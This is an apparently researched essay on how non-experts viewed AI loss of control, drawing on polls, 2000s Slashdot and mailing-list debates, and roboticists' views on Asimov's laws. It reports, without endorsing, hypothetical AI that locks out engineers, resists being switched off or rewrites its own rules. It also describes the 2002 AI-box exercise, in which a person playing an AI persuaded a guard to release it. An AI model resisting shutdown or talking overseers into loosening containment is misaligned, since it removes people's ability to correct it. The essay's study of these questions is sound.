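# How non-experts have thought about keeping AI under control, before and after large language models

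## Who counts as a non-expert, and what evidence records their views?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. Researchers now study it and governments write rules about it, but people with no part in building AI were arguing about it long before most of those researchers began. In March 2000, an anonymous commenter on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote in the thread *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us* that "there is no way in hell we're NOT going to build in safe-guards." Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

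The two statements differ partly because they are different kinds of evidence. The first is one person's remark about a magazine article, and the second combines the answers to a question that a pollster wrote. They may also reflect a change from confidence to fear.

### What loss of control means

An imaginary AI agent runs a regional electricity grid. It decides which power stations run, trades electricity and reroutes current after a fault. If a disgruntled manager orders it to black out a town and it obeys, that is misuse, meaning harm that people do on purpose with an AI system that works as they intend. If it starts a blackout that nobody ordered, and ignores the engineers who tell it to stop or has locked them out, they have lost control. If the company sacks its dispatchers because the agent does their work more cheaply, that is job loss, which happens only because the agent works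 well. Over-dependence comes later, once the last people who could balance the grid by hand have retired. Nobody then dares to switch the agent off, even though it still obeys every instruction.

Over-dependence overlaps with loss of control, because an off switch is little use when people rely on the system too heavily to press it. The two are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Training new dispatchers would cure the dependence but do little about an agent that ignores commands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, draws similar distinctions. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, and puts effects on jobs and human autonomy in a third group.

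Specialists disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the existing definitions and found no consensus. Some writers apply the term only to machines more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The most important difference for studying public opinion is whether the loss must be lasting. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they later regain it. The broader sense suits lay opinion better, because people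 who write comments or answer polls seldom specify whether control is eventually regained.

Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. The release would be misuse, and anything the system then did that nobody could stop would be loss of control. Lay commenters mix the two as well. In 2000, one Slashdot reader listed dependence on machines and losing control of "our new toys" as separate dangers, but explained the second by describing misuse, saying that new knowledge lets ever smaller groups harm ever larger populations.

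Framing also matters. It is how a speaker or a question presents the danger, who causes it and what would fix it. For example, "the AI went rogue" and "the company skipped the safety tests" could both describe the same incident on a power grid.

### Lay people and experts

A non-expert, or lay person, is someone who does not research or build AI for a living. This includes many people who know a great deal about computers. A Unix administrator in the Slashdot thread is a lay person, and so is the commenter who admitted to knowing "jack about nanotechnology, genetics, or robotics". The definition uses occupation because commenters sometimes reveal what they do, whereas nobody can grade the knowledge of someone writing under a pseudonym. Some comments also reveal insiders. One commenter was evidently helping to organise a conference on the subject, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the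 speakers. Programmers' forums therefore record the views of technically minded amateurs mixed with those of a few insiders, whom no one can filter out completely.

The essay that started the thread is hard to classify. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy was a famous programmer and chief scientist of the computer company Sun, but not an AI researcher. Sid Karin, a supercomputing director, wasn't one either. His reply that summer disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable (Karin 2000). Both men are lay people by occupation, but their readers took them for authorities, so their writing is better evidence of what the public heard than of what it thought.

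Journalists raise the same difficulty. A reporter who has never trained a model is a non-expert, but a newspaper article is full of other people's views, many of them from experts, and an editor chose it with readers in mind.

Some people started as non-experts and later became experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, was writing about superhuman AI on internet mailing lists in the 1990s as an amateur. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became one of the first organisations to work on AI safety full time. Each statement should be classified by what its writer was doing at the time, so Yudkowsky's early posts count as non-expert views even where he made nearly the same argument later as an expert.

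Experts also need to be divided into two groups, at least for the 2000s. Mainstream AI researchers worked in universities and company laboratories on problems such as vision, speech and planning. Safety advocates, who thought that future AI might endanger humanity, were a much smaller group around the Singularity Institute, a few philosophers at Oxford and some mailing lists. The two groups had little to do with each other, so there is no single answer to what experts thought in 2005. By 2026 they overlapped heavily. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, staff of safety organisations such as Apollo Research, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are both known for their scepticism about AI catastrophe.

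### Why November 2022 is the dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a chart in which economists compare how fast Americans took up new technologies. The economists count AI adoption from ChatGPT's release, which they treat as the first mass-market AI product. Two months later, 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or something like it, according to a Monmouth University telephone poll included in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). Most people asked about AI before the release had to imagine it or remember a film, but a large and growing share of those asked afterwards could try it.

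There is also much more evidence from after ChatGPT's release. By January 2024, the research group AI Impacts had collected 45 good-quality American surveys, of which about ten date from before the release and none from the 2000s. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 onwards and found that more than half were published in 2023 or 2024.

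The date is a much less clear boundary in people's minds. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking both warned in 2014 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, an open letter from researchers followed in January 2015, and newspapers covered all of this widely. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the polling company Morning Consult asked whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat (a danger to its survival). Half of Americans agreed and 31% disagreed. Language models had also made news before ChatGPT. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and in 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that the company's chatbot was sentient.

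In the spring of 2023, prominent researchers issued warnings about AI while millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time. A rise in worry after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could therefore come from using chatbots, hearing the warnings, or both, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Forum comments are dated and preserve people's reasons in their own words. They can't be used to estimate what share of the public held a view, because commenters choose themselves, a few write far more than the rest, and the number of commenters depends on the site. Joy's essay drew 408 comments on Slashdot. A day later, Meade (2000) posted the same essay on another forum, MetaFilter, under the title *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and got eight.

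Newspapers allow comparisons over periods for which no polls exist. A researcher can count articles about runaway AI in the same paper in 2001 and in 2021. The count measures what editors thought worth printing, which readers may not have cared about. Few scholars have used newspapers or social media. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys, 4.4% on social media and 3.2% on news coverage. More than a quarter concerned the United States. Hardly any covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most things a person can, so this large literature contains little about the systems that figure most in stories about losing control.

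Closed questions, which respondents answer from a fixed list, produce numbers that pollsters can compare across groups and, if they keep the wording identical, across years. However, the pollster decides what the answers mean. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), conducted in September 2025, included a question on whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing weapons or blackmailing users. 63% of adults said yes. Developing weapons sounds like misuse, while blackmailing users sounds like a system acting on its own, and the answers don't show which one a given respondent had in mind. Neutral pollsters write muddled questions too, but Demand Progress is an advocacy group, which is a reason to read its wording closely.

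Lists of statements to agree or disagree with have a further weakness, which is that respondents can agree with both hopeful and worried statements. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Expecting both is reasonable, so the first figure alone is not a good measure of pessimism.

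Open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words, come closer to capturing what is already on their minds. The answers tend to be short ("scary", "jobs"), and somebody has to sort them into categories, which depend on that person's judgement. In a deliberative panel, organisers choose a group of ordinary people, usually by lot, give them evidence and time to question experts, and record what they conclude. Their conclusions suggest what the public might think if it studied the matter, which may differ from what it thinks now. Panels are also small, and whoever picks the briefing papers and speakers has considerable influence over the outcome.

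### Sampling, weighting and margin of error

A poll can represent a country only if its respondents resemble the country's population. The traditional method is to select people at random. For its May 2026 survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) called random telephone numbers, including mobiles, and interviewed 1,316 adults. Another method is a probability-based panel, in which pollsters invite people at random to join and then survey them online, as in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). The cheapest method is an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys. Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined several opt-in panels.

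No method yields a sample that matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If men under thirty make up a tenth of adults but only a twentieth of the sample, each of them counts twice. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for caution about AI, polled 1,007 likely voters. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote among the weights, along with whether respondents passed attention checks. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that pollsters measure. The list does not include enthusiasm for technology, and people who fill in web surveys for fun may well have more of it than other people.

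The margin of error accounts for chance in who is sampled. For a percentage near 50, about 95 in 100 random samples of n people will land within 98/√n percentage points of the true figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a sample of 1,320 people, which gives 2.7 points. Weighting some people's answers more than others' adds uncertainty, which is measured by the design effect. Annenberg's was 1.67, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5, the margin Annenberg published. The survey was therefore about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 790 people.

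Not every pollster adjusts the margin of error for weighting. Demand Progress reported a margin of 2.19 points for 2,000 adults, exactly what the simple formula gives. Quinnipiac did adjust and reported 3.4 points for its smaller sample, so the two margins look more different than they should. The formula is even less reliable for opt-in panels, because it assumes that participants were chosen at random. A comparison between two polls is subject to the error in both, so if each has a margin of 3.4 points, a shift of less than about five points could be noise.

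A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effects of question wording. The AI Impacts list includes an example from 2023. In March, the research company Public First asked Americans how likely it was that advanced AI would make humanity extinct within a hundred years, and offered six options. The median answer was 1%. In June, the research group Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. Opinion surely did not change that much in three months. In Public First's poll, 1% was the third-lowest option, so people who had never thought about the question could pick it as a moderate-looking answer.

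### Worries that people accept and worries that they raise

Rethink Priorities' June survey also shows that people can agree that a risk is important without worrying about it much in daily life. Of its 2,407 respondents, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but 68% said they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

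Both answers can be sincere. Someone answering a closed question is told the danger, often with a suggestion that serious people believe in it, and only has to say yes, which is easy when saying no might sound complacent about extinction. Someone answering an open question has to think of the danger unaided and usually mentions only one thing, so they may mention a lost job or a fake video instead of a machine that nobody can switch off. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. That month Fox News asked voters for their reactions to AI in their own words, and 16% gave an answer along the lines of "afraid", "scared" or "dangerous". The comparison is rough because the samples differed and being scared of AI is vaguer than fearing for humankind, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

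A high figure on a closed question shows that people find a danger believable, and perhaps that they would accept a policy against it. It is weak evidence that they would mention the danger to a friend or change their vote over it. If few people raise the danger when asked an open question, that doesn't prove the rest are indifferent to it.

The Slashdot comments from 2000 are mostly unprompted, since no pollster supplied the words. But the readers were discussing extinction in response to Joy's essay about robots, engineered genes and self-copying machines, and many of their comments answer it point by point.

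## How did people online talk about controlling AI in the 2000s?

Bill Joy's essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* described several dangers. One came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that people would leave more and more decisions to machines, because machines made better ones, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". Another came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought robot industries would push the price of energy and space beyond what people could afford. Joy himself worried most about self-replication. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves, so a laboratory accident, or one malicious person with the right knowledge, might cause mass destruction. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He considered defensive shields but decided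 that they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. Instead he proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up certain kinds of research and verify that everyone had done so, building on its experience with biological weapons.

Markoff (2000) introduced Joy to newspaper readers as "an unlikely prophet" on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale. The Slashdot thread opened eight days later, and much of it is unrelated to the essay's argument. Several people complained about vi, a text editor Joy had written that Unix administrators have to learn, and one found it funny that its creator was talking about extinction. Others argued about Christianity, Java and the computer opponents in strategy games. The comments that address the danger often mix several arguments.

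### "We're making the damn things"

The anonymous commenter who saw "no way in hell" that people would leave out safeguards argued that people fear building something that destroys them, so they will take precautions. "We're making the damn things," the commenter wrote. Designers could restrict each machine to a narrow setting, such as the core of a nuclear reactor, or program it to obey the Three Laws of Robotics. In Isaac Asimov's stories, these laws require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming people or letting them come to harm, to obey people, and to protect itself. The laws were widely known by 2000. Roger Clarke, who traced their influence, quotes Asimov's remark that other writers "take them for granted, and expect the readers to do the same".

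The commenter's argument shows that people will want safeguards, but not that the safeguards will work or that everyone who builds a machine will install them. A machine that somebody forgot to restrain may therefore not be the only danger, and competent engineers may not be enough to prevent harm. "Surely your computer has done things you didn't intend," another Slashdot reader wrote, adding that a bug in a dangerous enough technology would be enough to cause harm, whatever its makers wanted. Joy had drawn the same lesson from decades of trying to make software reliable, and thought that engineers overestimated their ability to design things.

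A reader called rde suggested that engineers might "grow" an electronic brain that they didn't fully understand and then use it to make a smarter one. As rde wrote, "Undestanding would be nice, but I don't think it'll be necessary." Apparently without noticing, rde had raised a deeper problem. People who don't know how a machine reaches its decisions can't simply write a rule into it, so they can only train it to behave well and then check whether it does. An anonymous reader commenting on a later Slashdot post, Desp's *Online Book About Nano/AI*, made the related point that a truly good AI would not do only what people had programmed it to do.

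One commenter proposed raising machines instead of programming them, since AI "could be quite similiar to parenting". This at least allows for a machine that learns, but it assumes the machine would respond to upbringing as a human child does, which nobody in 2000 could have known.

### Dependence on machines

The danger in Kaczynski's passage comes from people choosing the convenient option again and again, and it requires no bug or rebellion. The obvious cure is to stop in time. One Slashdot reader, who had sorted Joy's fears into a list, hoped that anyone who disliked the arrangement could stay out of it, because the machines, busy providing for everybody else, "would hardly need to enslave or eliminate" the holdouts. But people can't opt out of a power grid the way they can give up a gadget. Someone else pointed out that people who avoid computers "still rely on electric power and water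 supply", and asked what regulates the power plants.

In *Bill Joy's Fears*, published on a personal web page, Kilty (2000) replied that it was "too late to worry about this". Kilty argued that the Earth could not support its population without technology, and that people had depended on crops and animals for thousands of years without worrying about it. That is true, but Kaczynski was describing a society whose decisions had become too complicated for people to make. This is a much stronger form of dependence than needing crops or a word processor, another of Kilty's examples.

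A Slashdot reader called MosesJones was happy to let machines make the decisions. The reader named Bill Clinton, Margaret Thatcher, Helmut Kohl and several other leaders, asked whether anyone trusted them more than "a sentient machine", and thought that machines could hardly do worse. The comparison leaves out what people can do after a mistake. Voters can remove a bad leader, but not the machines in Kaczynski's passage.

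### Machines that crowd people out

Moravec's robots harm people by competing with them. A Slashdot reader who signed as Ben applied this to jobs, asking, "Once we have AI who would be stupid enough to hire a human?" Ben argued that when earlier machines put people out of work, those people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI could do anything a person could learn to do, and do it more cheaply, no such jobs would be left.

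That isn't quite right, because people can still find work when machines are better at everything, provided their wages fall far enough. But Ben covered this case by asking next what happens when AI costs less than keeping a person alive. Ben called the underlying problem one of distributing wealth and offered no solution. Joy reported Moravec's solution, which was for governments to tax the robot industries and use the proceeds to support people. The machines in this scenario may obey their owners throughout, so it belongs under job loss unless the owners also lose the power to stop them.

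Some Slashdot readers doubted that people and machines would compete. The reader with the list compared robots to giant squid, which want little that people want, and expected robots to mine asteroids and other planets. A commenter called xant thought that machines would need electrical power "and that's about it", so a struggle between them and humanity would be like "orange trees competing with polar bears". However, xant also expected the machines to keep improving at collecting sunlight and to look for places to put more solar panels. Many of those places on Earth are farmland, so machines with modest needs and no malice could still get in people's way if there were enough of them.

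Kilty also objected that species usually survive a superior competitor, even if many individuals don't, and that the economy seemed to need "every warm body" it could get. The first point is little reassurance to those individuals. The second was a fair description of the labour market in 2000, but Joy was writing about 2030.

### Machines as heirs

Another Slashdot commenter, gilroy, asked "Who cares?" and argued that each generation replaces the last and that good parents want their children to go further than they did. Intelligent machines would be "heirs to Plato and Descartes, Jefferson and King", and gilroy didn't think it should matter that they were made of silicon. Gilroy thought the danger was prejudice in favour of flesh, which might delay or waste a great opportunity, and that people should get over it.

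The analogy works only if the machines resemble their makers in the ways that matter. Human children inherit most of their parents' emotional make-up and grow up among people. Whether an AI would care about Plato at all is the point in dispute, and Joy thought that robots "would in no sense be our children". The reader with the list was more careful than gilroy, accepting descendants of any form as long as they kept what humanity had learned about the universe, a condition that a successor could fail to meet.

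Some people expected humans to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. The computer designer Danny Hillis had told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. On Slashdot, ucblockhead predicted centuries of implants and genetic improvements, with no clear point at which humans ended and something else began. In reply, rde doubted that the change would be so slow, because once a robot could design a smarter robot, there would be "new generations coming along almost as fast as they can be built". Safety advocates later emphasized this idea, but rde mentioned it in passing and drew no conclusion about control.

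Joy had written about "gray goo", microscopic machines that copy themselves until they consume all life. A reader called Yogurt was willing to risk it for the chance of immortality: "I'm going to be goo in seventy years anyway." Mr. Slippery answered that "it's not just your life your gambling with - it's mine, too." They were discussing nanotechnology, but the objection applies to any technology whose builders accept a risk on everyone else's behalf, including a successor to humanity that only some people would welcome.

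### People with powerful tools

Other commenters thought the danger came from people. One called technology "the great equalizer" and expected it eventually to give every individual the power to destroy humanity, after which "it only takes one bad or insance person to end it all." The danger here is misuse, since the tools do exactly what their owner wants. Joy's remedy suits this danger well, because the surest protection against a madman with dangerous knowledge is for nobody to have it.

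Some of Joy's readers were more alarmed by his remedy than by the danger he described. On Slashdot, joneshenry accused him of proposing "a new class of thought crimes", and argued that Kaczynski, though brilliant and murderous, never came close to threatening the world, whereas governments carried out the mass killings of the twentieth century. Trei (2000) urged subscribers to two mailing lists on cryptography and privacy to look seriously at the essay, under the subject line *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*. In *The future doesn't need us*, posted to the Extropians list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, pruitt (2000) worried that the essay would become a "marketing slick" for "the statist crowd".

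joneshenry's history is sound for weapons that take factories and armies. Joy's claim was that the new ones would not, so the past can't settle the matter. The few people who discussed the essay on MetaFilter got closer to the crux. A user called plinth could make a resistor at home but not a transistor, and expected nanotechnology to be harder to make than a nuclear bomb. Another user, y6y6y6, replied that nobody has to make parts that are on sale, and expected "some really nasty stuff for script kiddies to play with" within thirty years. ("Script kiddies" are novice hackers who use other people's programs.) plinth's answer was that you can't buy what nobody sells. If so, governments could control the equipment and leave the knowledge alone, which is a milder remedy than Joy's.

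Relinquishment also gave ordinary readers nothing to do. The Slashdot commenter everstar understood Joy to want a moratorium on dangerous research, and said sarcastically that this should be easy for such a rational and cooperative species. "What am I supposed to do about it?" everstar asked. "Unplug my computer?"

### Too far off to matter

A strategy game player wrote on Slashdot that computers "thus far stink at game playing" and should not be flying aeroplanes. Kilty wrote that the prediction of a robot species by 2030 had no foundation, and was willing to bet that somewhere a copy of "Windows 2030" would crash. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a writer on another personal site argued that understanding intelligence would require new science, which nobody can predict. The writer had already worked in AI, so this may be an insider's view. Several Slashdot readers expected Moore's law,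 the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to produce computers with the capacity of a brain by about 2030. ucblockhead largely agreed about the hardware, but expected that making it think "will take centuries."

Kilty thought the bigger danger was "excessive worrying about the future" and the remedy was to get on with useful work. Kilty was right that Joy had not shown why powerful hardware would soon lead to a robot species. But if new science can't be predicted, nobody can promise that it is centuries away. It makes sense to wait on a distant danger only if people will get a warning and can act on it quickly. One Slashdot commenter suggested some warning signs but didn't say what anyone should do when they appeared. The signs were cars that drive themselves better than people do, telephone systems that callers can't distinguish from human operators, and the first self-replicating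 machine.

Past false alarms reassured some people. Steven Den Beste, on MetaFilter, had practised air-raid drills at school during the Cold War and had lost count of how many times people had predicted the end of the human race. On Slashdot, Mr. Slippery compared this attitude to a soldier ignoring a new sniper because all the previous ones had missed. The comparison is fair. A record of survival is some evidence that doomsayers exaggerate, but only survivors can look back on such a record, and it is a poor guide to a new kind of threat.

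### The Three Laws in 2004

The Hollywood film *I, Robot*, in which Will Smith plays a detective and robots turn on people, came out in July 2004. A Slashdot post with a review of the film, tyleremerson and Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (2004), drew 639 comments. Many are about the film, its soundtrack and its treatment of Asimov, but others examine the Three Laws much more closely than anyone quoted above did in 2000.

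These lay people's answers are weak evidence that opinion had shifted, because a safety advocate may have set the question. The submitter of the Slashdot post asked whether the laws were reasonable and linked to a campaign against them called "3 Laws Unsafe". Emerson (2004), the executive director of the Singularity Institute, had announced the campaign the day before on extropy-chat, a successor to the Extropians list. The username suggests that Emerson also submitted the Slashdot post.

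Some commenters questioned what rules for robots would mean in practice, and others doubted that robots could be made to follow them. One asked whether a robot forbidden to let people come to harm should tear the cigarette from a smoker's mouth, and another noted that cultures disagree about what counts as mental harm. A reader called pavon doubted that a robot could tell whether an unfamiliar action would hurt someone, since "Humans can't even do this." pavon expected useful robots long before law-abiding ones, and wanted engineers to look for practical safety measures in the meantime. Cavio thought it absurd to expect a foolproof version of three abstract rules from an industry that could not prevent simple memory errors. According to spitzak, a software bug might multiply the "cause no harm" instruction by a negative number, and the robot would then try to kill as many people as it could.

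People could also defeat the laws on purpose. A user might persuade the robot that an action would do no real harm, or that the victim was not really human. Armies would want robots without the First Law. Two children could keep a household robot busy for hours by taking turns telling it to pick up a broom and to leave it alone. These last examples concern who gives the orders, which the Second Law does not specify because it requires robots to obey human beings in general.

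Others defended the laws. A commenter called mark-t argued that a sensible robot would weigh the harms on each side. It would let people cross the road, because locking them up would certainly hurt them, while crossing only might. Where interests clashed, it would slightly favour humanity as a whole over any one person. This deals with the smoker, but only by letting the robot judge what is good for humanity. GwydionM raised the problem with that in *Ethics of "I' Robot*, on a programmers' forum. The film's computer, Viki, harms people because it believes it is protecting others. Another Slashdot reader claimed that smarter robots would be safer because they would foresee more dangers. Someone replied that Asimov's smartest robots were the most likely to put humanity above individuals.

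Asimov's admirers protested that all this missed the point. One wrote that Asimov had invented the laws to produce good plots and showed their flaws in nearly every story. A filmgoer on IMDb remembered the stories differently and called the film a "total fraud" because Asimov's robots could never break the laws. The disagreement helps explain why some people treated the three laws as a safety plan while others read them as a warning against relying on one.

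The most practical comment came from someone who had worked for an industrial robot company. Safety for people came first there. In practice, protecting the robot came before obedience, because customers constantly gave robots orders that would have damaged them. The company's rule was that a machine should stop when something went wrong, and nobody there was trying to give it a concept of harm. The company treated a robot that froze as a less serious fault than one that moved unexpectedly.

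### The off switch

People online in the 2000s gave several reasons why the simplest remedy, switching the machine off, might fail. In 2000, a Slashdot reader retold a short story in which scientists connect all the world's computers and ask them whether there is a God. "There is now!" the computers reply, and when a scientist reaches for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch in the "on" position. In Kaczynski's version, the machine doesn't need to protect itself because the people who depend on it dare not switch it off.

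A third reason was that the person at risk might not be the one who controlled the switch. In a reply to ucblockhead's forecast of computer implants, dsplat asked whether anyone would accept a device in their body that "can be deactivated by the manufacturer" and that they had no right to inspect. dsplat wanted to install the security fixes personally. For many programmers of the time, controlling a computer meant being able to read and change its software, and a company with a remote off switch threatened that control.

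Two commenters in the 2004 thread also jokingly proposed connecting every robot's brain to the internet and, if the robots rebelled, posting a link to them on Slashdot. Links on Slashdot regularly sent so many visitors to a website that it crashed. A more serious suggestion in the thread was to keep any AI on an isolated network until people had settled what rights it should have.

People discussed isolating AI on SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2001 for people who already took superhuman AI seriously. In 2002 a subscriber argued that a sealed computer with only a text link to the outside would hold a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a typed conversation, and the subscriber, playing the guard, agreed to let it out. They never published the conversation, so outsiders can't judge how he did it, and a person playing an AI proves little about a real one.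 But the exercise illustrated a weakness that the jokes and stories had mostly overlooked, that the person operating the switch can change their mind.

### Enthusiasts' mailing lists

The Extropians had been discussing intelligent machines for years, and their first response to Joy's article was partly exasperation. In a thread titled "further memespread, anti-nanotech/singularity", which den Otter (2000) joined, another member had joked that the adults were coming to spoil the fun. The singularity here means the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to transform the world. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, had expected "just another vapid shallow happytalk Wired article" but was surprised to find it thoughtful, and more surprised that nobody on the list seemed to have reacted to it.

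Subscribers to nettime, a list for critics of internet culture, had the opposite leanings. In *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, Cisler (2000) recommended the essay to the list "because of the credentials of the writer", but noted that others had said the same things before. Cisler quoted a passage about corporations developing dangerous technology for profit, which didn't mention robots that disobey. People on each list focused on the part of the essay that they were already arguing about. The Extropians and the cryptographers saw a threat to research and freedom, while Cisler saw a criticism of business.

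### A more general audience

There is much less evidence from people with no special interest in computers. In August 2004, around the time of the film, BBC (2004) invited listeners to its breakfast radio programme *Today* to email answers to the question "Will artificial intelligence be the end of us?" The invitation shows only that editors thought the subject would interest listeners.

*The ethical dilemmas of robotics* (Evans, 2007), a BBC News article from March 2007, discussed robot safety, robot rights and military robots, and nine readers' comments appear below it. Only one comment, from a reader in Bangalore, is plainly about losing control. The reader argued that a robot that draws new rules from its existing ones will become unpredictable, so people should set limits on its abilities in advance. Judged by their main points, four of the other comments object that robot rights are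 a distraction from something more urgent, such as oppressed people, animals or the American army's plans for automated combat units. Two discuss whether human beings will come to seem less special, which one reader fears and the other welcomes. One warns against treating machines as human, and one asks whether robots can yet do anything that nobody has told them to do.

Unlike in the Slashdot threads, hardly anyone commenting on the BBC article discusses how a safeguard would work, and the most common complaint is that robots don't deserve the attention. This difference is only suggestive, because nine comments are too few for percentages and an article that spends several paragraphs on robot rights will attract comments about them.

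Technically minded people also discussed what humans might owe to machines. In the comments on *A Robotic Bill of Rights* (2006), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, one reader asked whether the Three Laws would still be acceptable for a machine that could pass as human in conversation, or whether they would amount to slavery. In 2004, a Slashdot commenter had written that robots are simply tools and mind being owned no more than a car would. Another thought that denying rights to intelligent machines would provoke a revolt, so the safest policy would be to treat them well.

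### Who is missing

In 2000 only about half of American adults used the internet, and well under a tenth of the world's population did. Those who wrote about AI on Slashdot or the Extropians list were a small and unusual part of that minority. They had time to post, wrote in English and were mostly comfortable with computers. One Slashdot commenter in 2000 reminded the others that "there are a lot of people who don't even like computers". Pseudonyms hide the posters' age, sex and income, so researchers can't weight their comments to match a wider population, as pollsters do with survey responses. The threads also don't record the views of people who read them without posting, or of the far larger number who never saw them. Factory and office workers whose jobs were open to automation appear mainly as a topic of discussion.

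## How did AI researchers answer public fears in the 2000s?

Safety advocates thought people were right to worry about AI but shouldn't trust the Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known remedy. Most mainstream AI researchers who addressed the subject thought the worry was mistaken, but they also rejected the Three Laws, for many of the same reasons.

### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The Singularity Institute was recruiting volunteers for its campaign at least two months before *I, Robot* opened. Its plan, *3 Laws Unsafe* (Singularity Institute, 2004), called Asimov's laws "a popular view of how to construct moral AI". A blogger copied the plan in May. In July, Emerson announced the website, which would carry articles, a blog, a reading list and weekly poll questions.

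*Asimov Laws* (2004), a glossary entry from Accelerating Future, a website that shared the institute's outlook, argues that the laws look simple only because people already understand the words in them. People know without thinking that a surgeon's cut is not the kind of harm the First Law forbids, but a programmer would have to supply that knowledge, along with everything else people know about harm. In a 2004 essay summarised in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012), Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, similarly wrote that it was not straightforward to "convert a set of statements into a mind" that believes them.

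Anissimov next argued that even if the programmer succeeds, any set of rules contains conflicts and grey areas, and a robot may misapply a rule in a complex situation if it doesn't understand why the rule exists. Even a robot that applies the rules well at first might change them in unexpected ways as it reprograms itself to suit new circumstances. This last problem leads most directly to loss of control, because a robot that has rewritten its rules may no longer obey an order to stop, whereas people can switch off and repair one that misreads a rule.

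The institute's supporters also objected to restraining an AI with rules at all. The glossary entry calls the laws "adversarial" because they assume that making an AI friendly is like coercing a person into being friendly. The institute wanted to build an AI that cared about people, which it called "friendly AI". Safety advocates illustrated the difference with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would try to keep caring about them whenever it modified itself. An AI that was merely forbidden to hurt them would have no such reason to preserve the rule.

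The arguments about wording and conflicts are sound, and several Slashdot commenters reached them on their own. The alternative is less convincing, because "caring about people" is at least as hard to program as "harm". The Gandhi argument also applies equally to an AI with a slightly wrong idea of caring, which would protect its mistake. In the announcement, Emerson contrasted the Three Laws with the institute's own "detailed approach", but in 2004 this was only a written proposal. In *Robot Ethics*, the academics Blake, Stahl and Fairweather judged the institute's analysis insufficient and proposed a different approach.

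### What roboticists told Lee McCauley

Lee McCauley, who worked on robotics at the University of Memphis, had read Asimov at school and wondered whether researchers had ever considered implementing Asimov's laws of robotics. In about 2006, McCauley emailed a handful of them to ask, and published five replies on an undated web page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. In the email, McCauley wrote that the public seemed to have "a general fear of intelligent robots", blamed the media and Hollywood for it, and asked how far engineers could implement the laws. The reasons the five gave are still useful, but five people, some of whom McCauley had already met, can't represent a profession, and McCauley had more or less told them that the fear came from films.

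Maja Mataric, of the University of Southern California, wrote that all roboticists knew the laws but none took them seriously enough to include them in a robotics textbook. She said real safety software was too complex to reduce to a short ranking of rules. James Kuffner, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how anyone could encode "come to harm" in a digital computer. David Bourne, also at Carnegie Mellon, thought a robot should look before it moves its arm, but noted that it may miss someone and that looking is also an action with consequences. Bourne also disliked the Third Law, because most robots rightly refuse commands that would damage them. The Slashdot commenter who worked with industrial robots had made a similar point.

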